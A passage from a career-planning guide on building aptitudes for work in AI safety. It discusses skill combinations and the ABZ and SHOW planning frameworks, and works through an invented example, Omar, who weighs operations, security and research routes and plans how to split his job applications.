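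### Five aptitudes

Here is a rough judgement of how five aptitudes fare on Todd's criteria.

| Aptitude | Hard for AI | Needed to put AI to use | World could use far more | Slow to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Less so every few months | Yes | Yes | At senior level |
| Research | Choosing questions, more than running experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Management | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
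| Communication | Earning trust, more than drafting | Partly | Partly | Finding an audience is |
| Government work | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Engineering has the widest gap between junior and senior prospects. Todd thinks engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever. Teichman's interviewees described work at AI companies that requires years of experience, such as making a model less likely to produce harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Todd suspects that a month or two of learning to code is worth more than it used to be for people who don't want to be engineers, because they can get much further in that time. He is less sure about spending years on it.

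A beginner in research who only knows how to run other people's experiments is preparing for the part of the job that AI is taking over fastest. She still has to run some, because there is no obvious other way to learn which ones are worth running. She could use AI to run more of them, and spend the time she saves on choosing the next question and defending her choice to someone experienced. Todd warns that the standard for real expertise will keep rising, so people should aim for it only if they can reach the front of a field quickly and stay there.

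Management looks promising because organisations may end up with more managers, each overseeing a few people and many AI systems. Todd says there is already evidence that good managers of people are also better at managing teams of AIs, though he expects some middle managers to lose out. The work left to managers may not suit them all equally. Ellen scored 60% on her list of tasks for a job running research projects. If AI wrote all the updates for non-specialists and did half the budgeting, the job would lose nine of its 40 hours, including six spent on tasks she is very good at, and her score on the rest would fall to 53%. Deciding which experiments to drop, where she scored zero, would grow from a quarter of the work to almost a third.

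Anyone can now produce a competent article with AI, so a communicator needs readers who trust her. Todd recommends building a close relationship with a specific audience, and Karnofsky gave similar advice in 2021. Ellen's briefs are useful to the hospital's board partly because she knows what the members worry about and has told them before when a project was failing. She loses little by letting AI write the first draft, but she may lose the board's trust if she forwards a draft that leaves out the main risk.

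In government, the jobs most at risk are writing research briefings and handling administration. Todd expects people to keep wanting humans to make political decisions, and governments to adopt AI slowly. But newcomers have often learned whom to persuade, and when, by writing briefings for people who already knew. A graduate would therefore do better as a legislator's assistant, who can watch decisions being made, than as an analyst who works at a distance from them.

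### Breadth, depth and the missing junior job

Much of this favours breadth. If a technical skill may be obsolete in a few years, being able to learn a new one quickly is safer than having spent a decade on the old one. Todd thinks that fast, unpredictable automation makes long training less attractive, though he wouldn't rule out a year or two. A manager who can't program can also now ask AI to build a simple tool instead of waiting for an engineer.

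Someone still has to notice when AI is wrong. Suppose AI writes 20 analyses a week, of which 10% contain a serious mistake. An expert catches 90% of the mistakes and a novice catches 30%, so each week 0.2 mistakes get past the expert and 1.4 get past the novice. If people wrote two analyses a week with the same error rate, 0.02 mistakes would get past the expert and 0.14 would get past the novice. Using the expert instead of the novice therefore prevents ten times as much harm when AI does the writing. That advantage would shrink to what it was when people did the writing if AI made serious mistakes in only 1% of its analyses. The value of checking may therefore rise and then fall, as the number of bank teller jobs did.

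In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the model is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Its remaining major weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are probably also harder for a novice to spot.

People mostly learn to check work by doing it. A senior engineer recognises a bad design partly because she produced several herself as a paid junior. Suppose a junior costs $100,000 a year in salary and supervision and does $90,000 worth of work, so training her costs the employer $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $20,000, her work saves the employer only $20,000, and training her costs $80,000. Becker's theory predicts that few employers will pay this for a skill she could take to a rival. AI safety may badly need experienced people in five years, if the field has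 that much time, but a charity with 12 staff can't easily pay to train them for other employers.

A beginner can replace some of the lost practice herself. An engineer might write a small program on her own before asking AI for one, then explain every important difference between the two. A researcher might list the ways an experiment could mislead her before she reads AI's analysis of it. A researcher with "the models ran out of space to answer" on her list would have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake. Working like this is slow, so it makes sense only in the one area where she wants other people to rely on her judgement. She can let AI do more of the work elsewhere, and ask an expert to check anything important.

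For Ellen, that area is how projects go wrong. She knows this well in hospitals, but she may not notice that an experiment is failing when she reads about it in a cheerful AI-written progress report. After sitting in on a research team's planning meeting, she could ask AI to summarise the team's notes, and then mark everything in the summary that looks wrong or missing. She could ask one of the researchers to mark a clean copy, and then study whatever the researcher caught that she missed.

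## Writing a plan that combines the two

If Ellen learns to tell when an experiment is failing, she will have added a second skill to one she has spent six years building. Karnofsky recommended this order in his 2021 post, advising people to start with one aptitude, then watch for an opportunity to learn another that complements it. He generally wouldn't pursue several at once early in a career, because specialising is powerful.

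He gave the example of someone who is reasonably strong at both software engineering and management, and can therefore contribute more as an engineering manager than in either role alone. Research and communication also combine well. Nick Bostrom needed both to write *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book that brought AI risk to a wide audience.

In 80,000 Hours' collection of podcast interviews, *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), Chris Olah, who worked at leading AI companies without an undergraduate degree, says that many of his early contributions to machine learning were drawings that explained complicated ideas. He wasn't exceptional at illustration or in his knowledge of machine learning, but he thinks that for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining the two.

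Olah calls this looking for the Pareto frontier of skills. A person is on the frontier for two skills if nobody else is at least as good at both and better at one. Schools and employers train many people in the standard sets of skills, so it is hard to stand out with those. There is much more room to stand out with other combinations, since even 20 skills make 190 pairs.

Most of those pairs are useless, and Olah admits that choosing a good one takes some taste. He calls managing people plus technical skill "a huge superpower", and thinks scientists underrate web development. Some occupations, such as law, require credentials that no combination of skills can replace. Wiblin also worried about people who fall between two fields, like a philosopher of economics whom neither department wants. Olah answered that he had made his drawings for machine learning researchers, who could see their value.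 A second skill is therefore safest when it helps with a problem an employer already has.

How much a second skill adds depends on how a job uses the two. Lazear's model adds them together, but multiplying them may be more realistic for a job that needs both at once. Someone who scores 8 for management and 2 for security then has a combined score of 16. Another point in management would raise it to 18, while another point in security would raise it to 24. But a beginner who splits her first few years between the two may not be good enough at either to get hired, which is a good reason to follow Karnofsky's order.

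### Plan A, Plan B and Plan Z

80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* suggests building a long-term vision from two to five problems and one to five kinds of work. It advises most people to then spend longer on choosing their next step, which covers the next one to three years. Megan, one of the guide's examples, was studying in Beijing and wanted to work on international agreements about AI. Think tanks were the obvious next step, but being in China meant she could also apply to the US State Department in Beijing, which hired her to analyse Chinese social media. She later moved to the Department of Homeland Security.

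The guide organises the options into an "ABZ" plan, which 80,000 Hours adapted from a book by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Plan A is a person's best guess, which can be a particular role, a series of roles to try, or a transferable skill to build before thinking again. It therefore suits both people targeting a path and people building aptitudes. Plan B is two or three nearby alternatives, which are easiest to find by asking how Plan A is most likely to fail. Plan Z is a temporary way to pay the bills if everything goes wrong, such as returning to an old job or moving in with family.

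In Super Data Science's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd says he finds Plan Z perhaps the most interesting of the three. People's fear of failure is often vague, and failure sometimes looks less bad once they describe exactly what they would do if Plan A failed. If it still looks unacceptable, they should change Plan A to something that lets them take more risk later, such as a job that pays enough to save. Bill Gates took a smaller risk than it seemed when he started Microsoft. He had already worked on technology sales part-time for about a year and had arranged leave from Harvard, so he could have gone back.

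The order of the steps matters when one of them is hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* points out that people who leave academia after a doctorate struggle to return. Someone deciding between academia and policy should therefore usually try academia first.

### The SHOW framework

A person whose applications keep failing may not have any good alternatives to write under Plan B. Ryan Carey and Tegan McCaslin (2019), in *SHOW: A framework for shaping your talent for direct work*, suggested four places to look:

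- **Get Skilled.** Learn what the field needs in a job or degree outside it. Carey and McCaslin lean towards specialised skills, because "talented generalist" describes so many applicants.
- **Get Humble.** Assist someone more senior, as a research assistant, a personal assistant or an extra pair of hands at events.
- **Get Outside.** Do useful work that people in effective altruism tend to avoid, for instance in defence. Jason Matheny ran IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies.
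- **Get Weird.** Find something that fewer than ten people in the world are doing.

Carey had used or seriously considered all four. He trained as a doctor and did an internship at 80,000 Hours, where he heard that he would probably be more useful as a donor than as a researcher. He took a master's degree in bioinformatics to improve his maths and programming. Then he spent a year assisting a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When that project wound down, he went on to an internship and a research job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He learned much faster as an assistant than he had in a machine learning laboratory or from classes.

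Carey and McCaslin estimated that such organisations received about 30 times as many applications for research jobs as requests to be an assistant. A commenter objected that this compared advertised jobs with unsolicited emails. Carey then guessed that the ratio was between three and ten for advertised jobs. The ratio may have changed since, and AI can now do part of an assistant's work. Still, asking a researcher whether she could use help takes little effort.

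Getting weird is the riskiest of the four. Most ideas that nobody is pursuing are worthless, and a few are harmful. If ten people consider a dangerous project and nine rightly decide against it, the tenth may go ahead anyway, so asking for other opinions first is important. Wiblin suggested adding "Demonstrate", which means proving one's ability without taking up much of a senior person's time.

Carey would choose among the resulting options by comparing his chance of success in each, how far it would take him towards his goals, how much good it would do directly, and how many others were competing for it.

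### Omar's three options

Omar, an invented example, is 29 and has managed software projects at a payments company for six years. He has saved $48,000 and spends $4,000 a month, so he could live for a year without a salary. He has taken BlueDot's course and can write simple programs. He is choosing between information security, operations and a research fellowship.

He begins with what he does well, which is getting engineers on different teams to fix a security flaw by a deadline. He can practise this now, his company's head of security can judge how well he does it, and banks, cloud companies and AI companies all need it.

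Before resigning, Omar spends about 20 hours testing each option. For security, he writes an account of who might attack one of his company's products and how. The head of security corrects a third of it, then asks him to do another. For operations, he runs a one-day workshop for a local AI safety group, and the organiser says she would gladly hire him for the next one. For research, he tries to answer a small question about how companies test AI models. A researcher finds his report clear but sees nothing new in it, and he had kept putting off the work.

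Next he lists the tasks in each job. He could already do the tasks that take up about 75% of the hours in an operations job at a small AI safety organisation, 40% in a security specialist's job and 20% in a researcher's. Employers advertise about as many security jobs as operations jobs, but the AI companies want far more security people.

Omar could afford the fellowship. MATS offers fellows in its winter 2027 cohort $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. More than 80% of those who apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months get one. Omar has missed the September deadline, but he would barely need his savings if he joined a later cohort on similar terms. Getting in would be difficult, since a cohort has only about 120 fellows, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of MATS's selection data.

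MATS also reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That doesn't show how much a fellowship would help Omar, because many of those people might have found that work without one. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Omar drops the research tracks because of how his research test went, but he keeps in mind the MATS track for founders and generalists who want to start new projects.

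That leaves security and operations. In his list of jobs on Cold Takes, Karnofsky tells people without security expertise to expect to start in a junior role, probably outside AI. Omar guesses that he would spend two years in such a role, after which he could do 10 units of good a year at an AI company. He thinks he could do 6 a year in operations straight away. A small organisation may have nobody in charge of security, so he might take that over after a year and do 8 a year. As a researcher, he would probably do 4 a year, after spending a year on a fellowship and its extension.

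| Route | Good done in 3 years | Good done in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Operations only | 18 | 60 |
| Operations, then security as well | 22 | 78 |
| Two years of ordinary security work, then an AI company | 10 | 80 |
| Fellowship and extension, then research | 8 | 36 |

Adding security to an operations job does best over three years, and over ten it does almost as well as specialising. Specialising does better only if Omar has more than nine years left, and most of the forecasts he has read give him less. He therefore makes operations his Plan A and will choose employers with some security work he can grow into, though his comparison is a rough guess and assumes that he gets the job in each case.

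### Splitting the applications

Beard suggests putting about 25% of applications into dream jobs and 50% into the main target. The rest can go to safer jobs outside AI safety that build a particular skill for a year, depending on the person's situation.

To judge how many applications he needs, Omar looks at one person's records. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) describes the job search of Jim, an urban planning consultant who was 57 when he decided to change career. Jim applied for 24 jobs in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025. He got 50 rejections and one job, as operations director at MATS, a success rate of about 2%. His time log suggests he spent roughly four hours on each application. At that rate, Omar could send 40 in nine months by spending about four hours a week on them, although interviews and work tests would take more time.

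| Type of job | Applications | Guessed chance of an offer from each | Chance of at least one offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream: running security projects at a leading AI company | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Main target: operations at an AI safety organisation | 20 | 2% | 33% |
| Skill-building: security teams at banks and cloud companies | 10 | 10% | 65% |

If the results are independent, Omar has about a 40% chance of an offer from one of the first two groups and a 79% chance of an offer from somewhere. If he sent all 40 applications to his main target, his chance of an AI safety job would rise to 55%, but his chance of getting nothing would rise from 21% to 45%. His true chance of getting nothing is higher in both cases, because a weakness in his CV would hurt every application. An unemployed person should probably prefer the split, but Omar can lean a little more towards his main target because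 he still has a job he can live with.

### The plan and its review dates

Omar writes his plan in January 2027.

| | What he will do | When he will move on |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Apply for operations jobs in AI safety while keeping his present job, and take on security work once he is hired | If he has no offer by the end of September |
| Plan B | Join a security team, at his own company if possible, or apply for the MATS track for founders and generalists | After a year, when he will try Plan A again |
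| Plan Z | Stay in ordinary project management, or return to it | If he is out of work and his savings fall to $20,000 |

He chose $20,000 because he thinks it would take him four months to find an ordinary job, and he wants a month to spare. So if he resigned today, he could spend seven months looking for work in AI safety, not twelve. That is one reason to keep his job while he applies. He also needs to check that his old occupation is still hiring, because AI could make Plan Z less safe than it looks.

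80,000 Hours recommends a review every 6 to 24 months, or whenever a person gets important news about their career, with shorter gaps for people who are learning a lot. Omar sets his first review for the end of March and the second for the end of September. He decides in advance what would change his mind:

- **No interviews after 20 applications to his main target.** Jim's 27 applications in 2025 led to interviews at five organisations. If Omar's true rate were a little lower, at 15%, he would have only a 4% chance of getting no interviews from 20. He should stop applying and ask someone who hires for these jobs what is missing.
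- **Encouragement from AI companies.** If security managers there say they would interview him now, he should raise his estimate of 1%. Once it passes about 1.5%, an application to an AI company is worth more than one to his main target, going by the good he would do in three years.
- **Good evidence that he has more than nine years left.** He should then look again at specialising in security.
- **A bad second test.** If he dislikes his next piece of security work, he should apply for ordinary operations jobs and forget about the combination.

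Omar will have doubts between reviews. Sarah Eustis-Guthrie, who shut down a charity she had founded, told 80,000 Hours that she writes such doubts in a document and goes back to work, knowing she will return to them on a fixed date. At the review, Omar can ask what he would choose if he were starting from scratch. He should then explain his answer to a friend, since other people more easily notice when someone is continuing only because of the effort already spent.

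### How plans fail

Some people prepare for years without being able to say which employer wants what they plan to study next. 80,000 Hours has seen people use "keeping your options open" as an excuse for not thinking hard about what would be best. Before Omar pays for a security course, he should write down a job that requires it and the name of someone in that job who thinks it would help. If he can't, he should talk to someone in such a job first. Jim thought his main professional skills had barely improved during more than two years of looking, but he had come to understand the field and met people in it who would vouch for him. He might have missed both by taking more management courses.

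Employers can also stop hiring for a target role while someone is preparing for it. Vacancies usually fall before anyone announces the change, so Omar counts the suitable ones every three months. A fall from ten to seven could easily be chance. If demand hadn't changed and vacancies appeared independently, a fall to three or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time. If the count drops that low, he should ask people in the role whether employers have lost funding or have started filling the jobs privately. If they have lost funding, he should move to Plan B without waiting for September.

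Repeated switching is harder to recognise, because each move can seem sensible. If Omar changes direction four times in three years and needs six months to become useful each time, he will have spent two of those years getting started. The warning sign is that he leaves before finishing the test he set himself, usually after hearing about something more exciting. Leaving because a test went badly is not a warning sign, since he ran the test to find out whether to continue.

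People can switch between training programmes too. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, found that over 10% went on to do another fellowship. Some may have needed different training. But someone considering a third programme should ask what it would let them do that they couldn't after the second.

Unpaid work is the hardest to judge because it sometimes succeeds. Jim spent six months as the part-time volunteer chief operating officer of a small AI research group, mostly writing funding proposals. He listed the work on his CV, and three of the references he gave MATS came from people he had met while changing careers. He also had savings, a supportive family and 30 years of leadership experience. Marais, whose volunteering hadn't led to paid work, had heard of organisations taking advantage of people trying to enter the field. One person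 who replied to her had a mentor who was leaving AI safety because she needed an income.

Unpaid work is going badly if it has no end date, if nobody who hires people has looked at it, or if the organisation keeps asking for more without discussing pay. Omar takes on one project of at most 60 hours. When he delivers it, he asks what the organisation would pay for the next piece. If it wouldn't pay, he thanks them and spends his evenings on applications instead.
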